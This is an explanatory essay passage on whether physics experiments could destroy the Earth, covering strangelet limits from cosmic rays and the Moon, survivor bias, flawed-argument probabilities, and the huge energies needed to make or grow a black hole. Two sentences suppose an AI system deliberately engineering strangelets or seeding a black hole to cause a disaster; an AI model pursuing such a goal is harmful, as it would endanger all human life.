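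Astronomers have one prominent candidate for a strange star, the object at the centre of the supernova remnant HESS J1731-347. Its estimated mass is 0.77 Suns, with an uncertainty of about 0.2, whereas models of stellar explosions have trouble producing neutron stars below about 1.17 Suns. The object could still be an unusual neutron star.

Searches for strangelets have found none. Lunar soil contains fewer than one per 10¹⁶ ordinary nuclei, at least for the sizes and charges the search could detect. A balloon experiment reported two possible strangelets among cosmic rays in 1990, and a test flight of the AMS detector recorded two more odd events, but the much longer AMS-02 mission found nothing. At RHIC, the STAR experiment set a limit of less than one heavy strangelet per million head-on gold collisions, for strangelets that live longer than a tenth of a nanosecond.

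These results do not rule out large strangelets. *General relativistic hydrodynamic simulations of binary strange star mergers* (2024) finds that colliding strange stars would throw out enough small strangelets to exceed the limits from cosmic-ray searches. If each fragment were instead at least as heavy as 100 million protons, there would be far fewer of them, and those searches could have missed them.

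### Counting nature's collisions

Because the models are uncertain, physicists also look for evidence in nature. The cosmic-ray argument is that a collision is safe because the same kind of collision has happened many times in nature without disaster. Piet Hut and Martin Rees developed it in 1983 to assess whether a collision could make empty space collapse into a state of lower energy. Such a collapse would spread at the speed of light, so they counted the collisions in our past light cone, the part of space and time from which light could have reached us by now.

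Jaffe and colleagues updated the count and found about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy or above. If each had the same small chance q of starting a collapse, about 10⁴⁷ × q collapses should have happened. None has reached us, so q can hardly be much larger than 10⁻⁴⁷. For the 2 × 10¹¹ collisions planned at RHIC, the total chance is then at most about

2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

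RHIC collided gold rather than iron. Nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron among cosmic rays, and a collision like RHIC's needs two of them. This reduces the number of comparable collisions by a factor of 10¹⁰ and raises the limit to 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

The same argument applies to protons. Ellis and colleagues calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have struck the Earth, equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. They estimated that such collisions across the visible universe are equivalent to about 10³¹ programmes.

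The count of 10⁴⁷ is much less useful for strangelets, because a strangelet made in a distant galaxy would stay there and could destroy a planet without anyone on Earth noticing. The evidence therefore has to come from objects that astronomers can observe and that a dangerous strangelet would have destroyed.

#### The survival of the Moon

The Moon is a good test because it has no atmosphere. Cosmic rays that reach the Earth mostly hit light nuclei in the air, but on the Moon they strike rock in which about one atom in 80 is iron. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that iron nuclei with at least 10 GeV per proton or neutron have hit iron there about 10²⁸ times in five billion years. If one of those collisions had produced a dangerous strangelet that came to rest, the Moon would now consist of strange matter.

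The main difficulty is that a fast strangelet would probably break up in the lunar soil before it could stop. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so the debris keeps moving forward, whereas two nuclei that collide head-on in an accelerator can leave a strangelet almost at rest. Jaffe and colleagues considered several ways the speeds might vary. They then assumed that a strangelet made on the Moon was a million times less likely to survive than one made at RHIC, and calculated these limits.

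| Collisions on the Moon | Number in 5 billion years | Highest chance of disaster over RHIC's lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, 10 GeV or more per proton or neutron | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gold on iron, 10 GeV or more | 10²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, equivalent to RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, equivalent to RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | no useful limit |

They took the iron result at the lower energy most seriously, because iron should be nearly as good as gold for making strangelets and lower energies should be better. But the Moon offers little or no reassurance to anyone who insists on reproducing RHIC's conditions exactly. If collisions made only strangelets moving at the average speed of the two nuclei, none would survive in lunar soil, and the Moon would provide no limit.

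Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz avoided the problem of speed by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of these collisions would leave slow strangelets, which would drift into the clouds that form new stars. A dangerous strangelet would convert its star into strange matter in an explosion resembling a supernova. From the observed number of supernovae, the three physicists calculated that RHIC's chance of causing a disaster was below 2 × 10⁻⁸. But a strangelet that lived for a second would decay long before it reached a star, while in a laboratory it would have ample time to start growing. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would not face this delay, because it would already be inside rock.

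RHIC's results later strengthened the lunar argument. The collider also smashed together copper nuclei, which are close to iron nuclei in size, and Ellis and colleagues report that these collisions produced particles in the same pattern as gold collisions. The particles' speeds varied at least as widely as the lunar calculation assumed. This supports using iron and the assumed speeds, though only by analogy, since none of the particles were strangelets.

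The physicist Adrian Kent objected to the use of these limits to reassure the public. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied them by the world's population of about six billion. The limit from supernovae then allows up to 120 expected deaths, and a limit of 10⁻⁵ from the Moon allows up to 60,000. Jaffe and colleagues had described limits of this size as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but they removed the phrase after Kent's criticism and rested their case on theory. Kent argued that a standard comparable to the one for radiation hazards would allow a risk of no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even without counting future generations. He also stressed that the limits are upper bounds rather than estimates, so the true risk could be far smaller or zero.

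### Only survivors can count

Another weakness of the cosmic-ray argument is that nobody would be here to count collisions if a disaster had destroyed the Earth, so people would find a record of survival however common such disasters were. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) looked for evidence without this bias.

The evidence on strangelets comes from objects whose destruction would have left people alive to notice. None of the other planets in the solar system has turned into strange matter in 4.6 billion years. Astronomers have also seen planets of normal size pass in front of other stars, and many stars are more than ten billion years old. The Moon's survival is also useful evidence if its conversion would not have wiped out life on Earth.

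A collapse of empty space leaves no such evidence, because nobody could see it coming. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Suppose that disasters strike any region of space at a constant rate, on average once in a time τ. The chance that a region is still intact at time t is e^(−t/τ), so the planets on which observers find themselves have formation dates distributed as

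number of habitable planets forming at time t × e^(−t/τ).

If τ were short, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed earlier than the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom used estimates of when habitable planets formed to conclude, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that τ is more than 1.1 billion years. The chance of such a natural disaster is therefore less than about one in a billion per year. They put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year, assuming that nature produces dangerous events at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do.

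An earlier version of the paper used the Earth's late formation as evidence about all kinds of disaster. In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent pointed out that this fails for disasters that destroy only finished planets. A planet's chance of surviving its first few billion years is then the same whenever it formed, so its formation date is no evidence about the danger. Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent in the revised paper and use the formation date only for the collapse of empty space, which would destroy a region even before it had planets. Kent's other objection, which still applies to the 10⁻¹² figure, is that under the most cautious assumptions of Jaffe and colleagues, natural events outnumber those in accelerators by a factor of only ten rather than a thousand. This would weaken the limit to 10⁻¹⁰.

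### The chance that the argument is wrong

A tiny calculated risk is reliable only if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a standard rule of probability. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety study calculates P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that a flaw would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The total is then

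10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

about a thousand times the calculated risk. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so reducing the calculated risk from one in a billion to 10⁻³⁶ would hardly change the total.

Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the supernova argument. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong. They also note that RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the survivor bias in its safety case.

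P(X | not A) is the hardest number to estimate, and Ord and colleagues accept that nobody knows it. For strangelets, there are reasons to think it is small. A mistake in the lunar calculation would not make strange matter stable, give it a negative charge or help a hot collision produce it. Also, if two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. But the arguments from theory and from the Moon are not completely independent, because both require assumptions about how a collision would form a strangelet.

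The figure of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ therefore measures how strongly the evidence would count against an accelerator causing a disaster if the reasoning and the comparison with nature were both sound. It is not a realistic estimate of the probability of such a disaster.

### Arrangements with no natural counterpart

The comparison with nature fails if someone builds something that nature does not produce. Tegmark and Bostrom state that their limit applies to accelerators only if equivalent events are more common in nature. An ordinary collider meets this condition fairly well because cosmic rays also collide at random. A person or an AI system trying to cause a disaster could instead choose the conditions, for example by catching strangelets, slowing them and shielding them from anything that would break them up.

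One way to make a positive strangelet grow would be to feed it neutrons, which it would not repel because they have no charge. But the growth would stop as soon as the supply did, because a positive strangelet cannot absorb the nuclei around it. A large nuclear power reactor releases only about 12 kilograms of neutrons a year and needs many of them to keep running.

Another possibility is to put a positive strangelet inside the Sun, where the heat would strip away its electrons. Ellis and colleagues mention Kent's speculation that it might grow there if some unknown mechanism could carry it from an accelerator to the Sun's interior. A spacecraft might do this, although the strangelet would have to survive the journey. The electrical barrier around a large lump would still keep protons out. Di Clemente and colleagues find that it does so at temperatures up to about ten billion degrees, and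 the centre of the Sun is at only about 16 million. The outcome is less certain for a very small strangelet with a charge of one or two, because protons could tunnel through its weaker barrier.

If strange matter is unstable, neither method would work, however well it was engineered. If it is stable, the survival of the Moon and stars shows only that natural collisions have not produced a dangerous strangelet. Whether a deliberately built arrangement could do so depends on the stability and charge of strange matter, which nobody can yet calculate reliably.

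## Making a black hole

Nobody knows whether strange matter exists, but astronomers have found many black holes, regions whose gravity is so strong that not even light can leave them. Any mass would become a black hole if it fitted into a small enough space. The Schwarzschild radius gives the size:

r = 2GM/c²,

where M is the mass and G is the gravitational constant. The factor 2G/c² is 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres per kilogram. One kilogram would therefore have to fit within a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, more than 500 billion times smaller than a proton, and the Earth within about 9 millimetres.

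| Mass | Schwarzschild radius | Average density at that size (kg per cubic metre) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilogram | 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ m | 7 × 10⁷⁹ |
| Asteroid 1 km across | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ m | 3 × 10⁵⁵ |
| The Earth | 9 mm | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| The Sun | 3 km | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 140 million Suns | 400 million km | 1,000 (as dense as water) |

An atomic nucleus has a density of about 2 × 10¹⁷ kilograms per cubic metre. The density required to form a black hole falls as the square of the mass, so anything lighter than about nine Suns would have to become denser than a nucleus first. Very large masses need no compression. *The Physics of Black Holes and Their Environments* (2025) notes that even a thin gas must collapse if it extends far enough.

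For a small black hole, compression is a greater obstacle than energy. One kilogram of mass is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which the New Carlisle data centre would use in under three years at full capacity.

The formula applies to a sphere. For other shapes, physicists use the hoop conjecture, which Kip Thorne proposed in 1972. It states that a black hole forms when a hoop with the Schwarzschild radius can pass around the mass in every direction, so squeezing matter into a long, thin rod would not be enough. Computer simulations support the conjecture, but nobody has proved it (Blas, Cardoso and Ezquiaga, *Can black holes be formed by focusing radiation?*, 2024).

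### The Planck energy

Colliders concentrate energy better than any other machine, so a collision between two particles is the obvious way to make a very small black hole. Quantum mechanics determines how much energy it would take. Nobody can confine a particle of energy E to a region much smaller than ħc/E, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. This quantum size shrinks as the energy rises, while the Schwarzschild radius of the same energy, 2GE/c⁴, grows. Leaving aside a factor of two, they are equal when

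E = √(ħc⁵/G) = 2.0 × 10⁹ joules = 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV.

This is the Planck energy. Particles with much less energy are too spread out to form a black hole, however accurately they collide. At the LHC's record collision energy, their quantum size is about 4 × 10²⁹ times the Schwarzschild radius for that energy.

Two billion joules is the energy in about 57 litres of petrol, or one full car tank. A tonne of matter moving at two kilometres per second has the same energy, but it is spread across some 10³⁰ protons and neutrons. Casher and Nussinov argue in *Is the Planck Momentum Attainable?* (1997) that the difficulty is giving all of that energy to a single proton.

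### An accelerator larger than the Sun

A charged particle in an electric field gains energy equal to its charge times the field times the distance it travels. For a proton to reach the Planck energy, the field times the distance must equal 1.2 × 10²⁸ volts, so the accelerator's length depends on how strong a field its builders can sustain.

In Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe*, Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb estimates that a particle accelerator built with existing technology would need to be 10,000 light-years long. He thinks laser-driven waves in plasma, a gas of charged particles, could shorten it by a factor of 10,000. Casher and Nussinov put the strongest electric field that solid materials can withstand at about ten billion volts per metre.

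The most detailed analysis is Lacki's *SETI at Planck Energy* (2015), which is about whether astronomers could detect such a machine if an alien civilisation had built one. Lacki takes the critical field, 1.3 × 10¹⁸ volts per metre, as the upper limit on the machine's electric field. A stronger field would lose energy by creating pairs of electrons and positrons (the electron's antiparticle), even in empty space.

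| What limits the field | Length or width of the accelerator |
|---|---|
| Existing technology | 10,000 light-years |
| Strength of solid materials | 100 light-years |
| Laser-driven plasma | 1 light-year |
| Magnetic fields that deform atoms | several thousand times the distance from the Earth to the Sun |
| Creation of pairs in empty space | 13 times the radius of the Sun |

The width estimated for a machine that uses magnetic fields is probably too small. Atoms deform at about 100,000 tesla, some 12,000 times the field of the LHC's main magnets. A field that strong would push its magnets apart with about 4,000 times the highest pressure that Casher and Nussinov estimate any material can bear. With fields weak enough for materials to contain, the machine would be nearly three light-years across.

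A ring-shaped accelerator has another problem, because charged particles radiate energy when they travel in a curve. Casher and Nussinov calculate that even in a ring as wide as the visible universe, a proton that reached 4 × 10¹³ GeV would radiate away all its energy in a single lap. That is 300,000 times less than the Planck energy, so an accelerator would have to be practically straight to reach the Planck energy.

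Any such machine would also be close to collapsing into a black hole itself. A field of strength F that fills a region of size R stores energy proportional to F²R³, and the region collapses if this energy exceeds roughly Rc⁴/G. The product F × R therefore has a maximum that does not depend on the region's size. A particle gains energy equal to its charge times F × R, so this energy also has a maximum. For a proton it is about 10¹⁸ GeV, or a twelfth of the Planck energy. Lacki suggests that builders might exceed this limit by confining the field to a thin tube, although the tube could be unstable, or by using particles with a larger charge, if any exist.

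### Is the Planck energy out of reach in principle?

Casher and Nussinov believe that no accelerator could give a particle the Planck energy, even in principle. They first suggested this in *Some Speculations on the Ultimate Planck Energy Accelerators* and later tried to show that every type of design fails.

In a straight accelerator made of ordinary materials, the proton would lose energy because its own field would create particles in the walls. To limit this loss, the pipe would have to be about 1,000 kilometres wide, with walls about as thick, which would give it a mass of some 20,000 Suns. The proton would also have to stay within 10⁻¹¹ metres of its path, less than the width of an atom. Nobody could correct its course on the way, because a signal could not reach the next magnet far enough ahead of the proton. Over 100 light-years, light would gain less than 10⁻²⁰ metres on a proton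 with the Planck energy.

The physicist William Unruh proposed using gravity instead. A neutral particle would swing back and forth between two black holes, each orbiting a heavier one, and gain energy at every turn, much as a spacecraft does when it passes a planet. It would need about fifty turns. Even if each turn multiplied any error in the particle's path by only ten, the initial aim would have to be accurate to one part in 10⁵⁰, which quantum uncertainty rules out.

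Some of the argument is weaker. Casher and Nussinov calculate that a rocket would need the mass of 10¹⁷ Suns to accelerate a 100-kilogram laboratory to 99.5 per cent of the speed of light, even if it turned all its fuel into light. This appears to be a mistake, since the standard equation for such a rocket gives about two tonnes. Showing that some designs fail also does not prove that every other design would fail.

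Lacki replies that their claim holds only if large amounts of matter cannot travel at very nearly the speed of light. But gamma-ray bursts, the brightest explosions known, eject streams of matter whose particles each have 100 to 1,000 times their rest energy. If a particle reached a thousandth of the Planck energy inside the fastest of these streams, an outside observer could measure the full Planck energy. Lacki therefore considers reaching that energy "technically allowed if extremely difficult".

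But to make a black hole, two particles, each with about the Planck energy, would have to collide head-on. A fast-moving stream hitting something at rest would not make one. If a proton with the Planck energy struck a stationary proton, the collision energy would be only about 5 × 10⁹ GeV, less than a two-billionth of what is needed.

### The cost of one collision

Lacki estimates that, even with two such beams, only about one collision in 10⁴¹ would involve the physics of the Planck energy. The cross section for a process at very high energy is roughly the square of the particles' quantum size, so it falls as the square of the energy. At the Planck energy it is about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁹ square metres, close to the surface area of the black hole that might form. The cross section for ordinary collisions between the protons would be far larger, at about two barns, or 2 × 10⁻²⁸ square metres.

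In an ordinary collision a proton loses about a tenth of its energy, which the accelerator has to replace. The minimum energy for one expected event is therefore

0.1 × Planck energy × (ordinary cross section ÷ Planck cross section) ≈ 10⁴⁹ joules.

This energy is equivalent to the mass of about 70 Suns, which Lacki rounds to 100. The Sun would take about 10¹⁵ years to emit that much. Building the accelerator would take additional energy, and the collisions would also need more because quarks and gluons each carry only part of a proton's energy.

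Colliding other particles would waste less energy. Neutrinos, for example, hardly interact with each other, so a neutrino collider would need the energy equivalent of about a tenth of the Moon's mass. That is still more than a million times the energy needed to pull the Earth apart. Neutrinos also have no charge, so electric and magnetic fields cannot accelerate them.

### What extra dimensions would change

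These figures assume that gravity follows the inverse-square law down to the smallest distances. In 1998 Nima Arkani-Hamed, Savas Dimopoulos and Gia Dvali proposed that it might not. In their theory, called the ADD model, space has extra dimensions curled up too small for anyone to have noticed, and gravity is the only force that spreads into them.

With n extra dimensions, gravity at very short distances would be proportional to 1/r²⁺ⁿ instead of 1/r². It would grow much faster as two particles approached, so it would become strong at a larger distance and a lower energy. The true Planck energy could then be a few thousand GeV, low enough that the LHC could make black holes. According to standard theory, they would evaporate at once into a spray of energetic particles that experiments could recognise.

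The LHC's experiments have searched for such sprays since 2010 and found no black holes. Under the most favourable assumptions, their results exclude black holes with masses up to about 10,000 GeV. *A search for microscopic black holes, string balls, and sphalerons* (2026) tightened the limits. In a model with four extra dimensions and a true Planck energy of 4,000 GeV, it excluded masses about 1,400 GeV higher than the previous CMS search had. Three-fifths of this gain came from a better description of how quarks and gluons share a proton's energy, and only a fifth came from more data.

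The rebuilt LHC could exclude somewhat heavier black holes. *Constraining ADD black holes at the LHC with √s = 14 TeV* (2026) calculates that with three extra dimensions and a true Planck energy of 1,000 GeV, collisions at 14,000 GeV could exclude masses up to 11,830 GeV. If about a third of the collision energy escaped as the black hole formed, the limit would fall to 7,650 GeV. Such limits cannot rule out extra dimensions, because the true Planck energy could lie anywhere above the collider's reach.

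### Black holes from light

Light has energy and therefore gravity, so enough light in one place would also form a black hole. Physicists call this a kugelblitz. One with a radius of a metre would take 6 × 10⁴³ joules, about as much as the Sun emits in five billion years.

A tighter focus does not reduce the power required. Parallel beams of light do not attract each other, so a single beam would not collapse, and Blas and colleagues consider two beams that meet head-on. If each has power P and they overlap in a spot of width l, the light in the spot at any moment has a mass of

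M = 2Pl/c³.

Narrowing the spot makes the light more intense, but the light also crosses it sooner, so the mass inside falls in proportion to l. The mass needed for a black hole also falls in proportion to l. The width cancels out, which leaves

P > c⁵/4G ≈ 9 × 10⁵¹ watts.

All the stars in the visible universe together emit less power than this. Even the black-hole mergers recorded by gravitational-wave detectors peak at about 4 × 10⁵⁰ watts. Using more beams would reduce the power needed from each beam but not the total. Blas and colleagues add that the limit might not hold if space has extra dimensions.

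#### Light that turns into matter

*No black holes from light* (Álvarez-Domínguez, Garay and colleagues, 2024) identifies another obstacle. Just before a sphere of light one metre in radius collapsed, its electric field would be about 10²⁷ volts per metre, nearly a billion times the critical field. Long before that, the light would start to turn into electrons and positrons, which the field would throw out of the sphere at almost the speed of light, along with their energy.

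Their model supplies light to the sphere at a constant rate and subtracts the energy that the pairs carry away. This loss rises as the cube of the field, so the field stops growing once the loss equals the supply. To make the final field ten times stronger, the light must be a thousand times more intense. For a black hole to form, the model requires

intensity × radius > 10⁸³ watts per metre.

Making a black hole with a radius of one metre would require light with an intensity of 10⁸³ watts per square metre, while the best lasers reach 10²⁷. The conclusion covers radii from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁸ metres. Larger black holes could form in fields too weak to create many particle pairs. But one with a radius of 10⁹ metres would take as much energy as a bright quasar, the centre of a distant galaxy, emits in over 10,000 years.

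The model behind the figure of 10⁸³ breaks down at much lower power, so the figure is not an exact requirement. The model assumes that pairs leave the sphere much faster than light fills it, which is no longer true once the total power reaches about 10⁵¹ watts. Brighter light could fill the sphere before the pairs had time to escape. The calculation still shows that light cannot build up gradually, so making a black hole from it would require delivering all the energy almost at once. That takes about the power that Blas and colleagues calculated.

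Trapping the electrons and positrons would help very little. In the thesis *Quantization of Charged Fields in the Presence of Intense Electromagnetic Fields*, Álvarez Domínguez (2025) finds that they would radiate away much of their energy if they were slowed down or made to move in circles. At best, trapping them would reduce the loss about a thousandfold, which would lower the required intensity only to about 10⁸⁰ watts per square metre. Álvarez Domínguez also corrects the original calculation, which counted only half of the loss, and calls black holes made from light "highly implausible" in today's universe rather than impossible.

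#### Objections from Loeb and Page

In *Comment on "No Black Holes from Light"*, Loeb (2024) objected that the calculation ignored gravity, and gave two counterexamples. First, just after the Big Bang, a large region with about twice the average density could have collapsed even though it was mostly radiation. Electron-positron pairs would not have prevented this, because they turned back into light as fast as they formed. Second, enough dilute light could collapse without creating any pairs. A sphere of room-temperature radiation about 160 million light-years in radius would be a black hole.

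In *Reply to Comment on "No Black Holes from Light"*, Álvarez-Domínguez, Garay and colleagues (2024) replied that they had accounted for gravity and found it too weak to hold the pairs until the last stage. They had also excluded the early universe from their claim, and Loeb's giant sphere is far larger than 10⁸ metres. Loeb's examples are correct physics, but no person or machine could build either one.

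Page (2025), in *Light Black Holes from Light*, found a loophole within the disputed range of sizes. Pairs form only where light waves travelling in different directions overlap. Page imagines two flat pulses, each much thinner than it is wide, approaching head-on. In one example, the black hole's radius is 24 times the thickness of a pulse. All the necessary energy is within its own Schwarzschild radius before the pulses overlap enough to create pairs, so the pairs form inside the black hole and cannot get out.

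In principle this would work for black holes of almost any mass above the Planck mass, about 22 millionths of a gram. But nobody can focus light to a spot much smaller than its wavelength, so a black hole made from visible light would have to be at least about half a thousandth of a millimetre across, with a mass of some 10²⁰ kilograms. Its energy, which the Sun would take over a thousand years to emit, would have to arrive within about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. Smaller black holes need shorter wavelengths, and the smallest need single particles of light with about the Planck energy, which is the energy equivalent of the Planck mass. Page agrees that no foreseeable human activity could produce a black hole in this way.

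### Squeezing matter

Matter resists compression mainly because electrons, neutrons and quarks obey the exclusion principle. Squeezing them together forces them into higher-energy states, which creates pressure even at absolute zero. Heat and the repulsive part of the nuclear force add to this pressure.

A rough calculation shows how much energy it would take to overcome. If N particles share a sphere of radius R, each has a space about R/N^(1/3) wide and so an energy of at least about ħcN^(1/3)/R. The total is ħcN^(4/3)/R. The sphere becomes a black hole when its total energy reaches roughly Rc⁴/G, which gives

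energy needed ≈ N^(2/3) × Planck energy.

For one particle, the formula gives the same energy as for a collision. A kilogram of matter contains about 6 × 10²⁶ protons and neutrons, so compressing it into a black hole would take about 1.4 × 10²⁷ joules, more than two million years of the world's energy supply. That is about 15 billion times the energy equivalent of the kilogram, so almost all of the black hole's mass would come from the energy used to compress the matter. For the Earth, the formula gives nearly ninety times the energy equivalent of the planet's mass.

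No known device could apply such a force. Solid walls would give way first, and a shell of explosives or lasers would have to push almost perfectly evenly, because any weak spot would grow and let material escape. *Calling the Brane Next Door* (2026) lists this instability, the pressure of the matter and its opacity to radiation among the obstacles to making artificial black holes. Laser-fusion experiments, which face the same instability, compress hydrogen to hundreds of times the density of water, whereas a kilogram of matter would have to reach nearly 10⁷⁷ times the density of water to become a black hole.

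Gravity helps only when the mass is very large. The energy needed grows as N^(2/3), where N is the number of protons and neutrons, while the energy equivalent of the matter grows as N, so a large enough mass contains the energy needed for its own collapse. By the rough formula, this happens when N is about 2 × 10⁵⁷, or nearly twice the mass of the Sun. Squeezing such an object does not make it more stable, because its gravity increases as fast as its pressure.

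More careful calculations give two thresholds. Electron pressure can support a core of up to about 1.4 Suns, called the Chandrasekhar mass. A heavier core shrinks until its electrons and protons merge into neutrons, whose pressure can support it as a neutron star. Casher and Nussinov estimate that neutron pressure also fails at two to three times the Chandrasekhar mass, or about 2.8 to 4.2 Suns. More recent estimates are between two and three Suns.

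A star can be much heavier than this without collapsing while fusion keeps its gas hot. Once the core of a massive star has turned to iron, it has no nuclear fuel left, and if it is heavy enough, nothing stops it from collapsing. This is how black holes usually form. The Sun is too light to become one, and adding all the planets would increase its mass by little more than a tenth of a per cent, so making a black hole through gravitational collapse would require bringing in at least another star's worth of matter.

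## Whether a small black hole could consume the Earth

Nobody knows a practical way to make a black hole. If there were one inside the Earth, it would gain mass by swallowing nearby matter, a process called accretion, and lose mass by giving off radiation. If it gained mass faster than it lost it, the Earth would supply most of the matter and energy for its growth, and an AI system would need to supply only the initial black hole.

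### Evaporation

In 1974 Stephen Hawking calculated that a black hole should radiate like a hot body, an effect now called Hawking radiation. Quantum theory implies that pairs of particles and antiparticles appear near the black hole's edge. One member of a pair can fall in while the other escapes, and the escaping particle's energy comes from the black hole's mass.

The temperature is inversely proportional to the mass. A black hole as heavy as the Sun would be less than a ten-millionth of a degree above absolute zero, while one of 10¹¹ kilograms would be at about 1.2 trillion degrees. As a black hole loses mass, it gets hotter and radiates faster. If it emits only light, its lifetime is

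lifetime = 5120πG²M³ ÷ ħc⁴ = 8.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ seconds × (mass in kilograms)³.

A hot black hole also emits electrons, neutrinos, quarks and other particles, which can shorten its life by a factor of up to about 200. With these particles included, a black hole of 1,000 tonnes lasts about 0.4 seconds and one of a million tonnes lasts about 13 years.

A black hole can still be dangerous as it evaporates. Over its 13-year lifetime, the million-tonne black hole would release 9 × 10²⁵ joules, more than 200 times the energy of the impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs. But it would swallow very little in that time, so whoever made it would have to supply nearly all of this energy.

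### Accretion and the break-even mass

A black hole at the Earth's centre would pull in matter from far outside its own edge. Its gravity overcomes the pressure of the surrounding material within a distance of about GM/v², where v is the speed of sound in that material. Matter flows in through a sphere of this radius at roughly the speed of sound. Multiplying the sphere's area by the density ρ and the speed gives the rate named after the physicist Hermann Bondi:

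mass gained per second = 4π × (GM/v²)² × ρ × v = 4πG²M²ρ/v³.

At the Earth's centre, where the density is about 13,000 kilograms per cubic metre and the speed of sound is about 10 kilometres per second, a black hole with a mass of M kilograms would absorb 7.3 × 10⁻²⁸ × M² kilograms per second. A black hole of 10¹¹ kilograms, with about a fifth of the radius of a proton, would absorb 7 milligrams per second.

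A black hole's accretion rate increases as M² and its evaporation rate decreases as 1/M², so the two balance at a single mass. That mass is 5 × 10¹⁰ kilograms if only the emitted light is counted, and slightly more than 10¹¹ kilograms if the other emitted particles are included. *Dark Matter, Destroyer of Worlds* (Acevedo, Bramante and colleagues, 2021) studies black holes that might form if dark matter collected at the centre of the Sun or the Earth. It finds that accretion of ordinary matter is negligible below about 10¹¹ kilograms, which agrees with this estimate, but it does not specify which body the figure is for. The same calculation for the Sun gives a mass seven or eight times higher, because the speed of sound there is much greater.

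The balance is unstable. A slightly lighter black hole shrinks, heats up and evaporates, while a slightly heavier one grows and cools. Growth is slow at first because the rate is proportional to the square of the mass. Without evaporation, the time to swallow the planet is v³/(4πG²ρM), where M is now the starting mass, and the first doubling of the mass takes half of that time.

| Starting mass (kg) | Schwarzschild radius (m) | Energy equivalent (joules) | Time to swallow the Earth |
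|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 9 × 10²⁷ | over 400 million years, if it grows at all |
| 10¹² | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 9 × 10²⁸ | 44 million years |
| 10¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² | 9 × 10³¹ | 44,000 years |
| 4.4 × 10¹⁶ | 6.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.9 × 10³³ | 1,000 years |
| 4.4 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.9 × 10³⁶ | 1 year |

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, calculate a minimum of 47 million years for a black hole of 10¹² kilograms, close to the figure in the table. The times could be up to four times as long, because the factor of 4π in the formula falls towards π for matter that is hard to compress.

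Even the smallest black hole that could grow contains as much energy as the world economy uses in 15 million years. One that could consume the Earth within a thousand years contains about 16 times the energy needed to pull the planet apart, so anyone who could supply that much energy could destroy the Earth without a black hole.

### Light from the falling matter

Matter gets hot as it falls towards a black hole, and the light it emits pushes back on the matter behind it. If enough light escapes, its pressure limits how fast matter can fall in. Astronomers call this maximum rate the Eddington limit. At this rate, a black hole grows exponentially. In Giddings and Mangano's formula, the time it takes to grow by a factor of 2.7 is 230 million years multiplied by the fraction of the infalling mass that escapes as radiation.

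If a tenth of the mass falling in escaped as radiation, the black hole could double its mass at most once every 16 million years. The black hole that would otherwise swallow the Earth in a thousand years needs 27 doublings to reach the planet's mass, so it would take over 400 million years. While growing, it would emit at least 5 × 10¹⁷ watts, more than four times the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Once this heat reached the surface, it would make the planet uninhabitable, long before the black hole had swallowed much of the Earth.

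Giddings and Mangano doubt that the limit would apply. Matter that falls in evenly from all sides radiates inefficiently, and light in the Earth's core travels only about half a centimetre before it scatters. The thousand-year black hole draws in matter from about three centimetres away, so the infalling matter would carry most of the light in with it. The limit is more plausible for much smaller black holes, because light can cross the region they draw matter from with little scattering, but Giddings and Mangano find that even these would have difficulty reaching it.

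### The fear about the LHC

A black hole made at the Large Hadron Collider would weigh at most about 2.5 × 10⁻²³ kilograms, far below the break-even mass. It could form only if space has extra dimensions, and it should then evaporate after about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. The physicists who predicted such black holes assumed that they would evaporate. But in 2001 Savas Dimopoulos and Greg Landsberg suggested using them to test Hawking's theory of evaporation. According to Ord and colleagues, critics then began to ask whether anyone could safely assume that the test would confirm it.

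In CERN's 2008 safety review, Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment had been sensitive enough to detect Hawking radiation directly. But they give a reason for decay that does not depend on Hawking's calculation. If quarks and gluons can combine to form a black hole, the black hole has no conserved property that they lack, so quantum theory allows it to break up into them again. If it forms quickly, the same process should also let it decay quickly.

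Giddings and Mangano nevertheless assumed that both arguments were wrong and asked what a stable black hole would do. The comparison with cosmic rays is imperfect because a black hole made by a cosmic ray might move fast enough to pass straight through the Earth. The comparison has the same problem for strangelets on the Moon.

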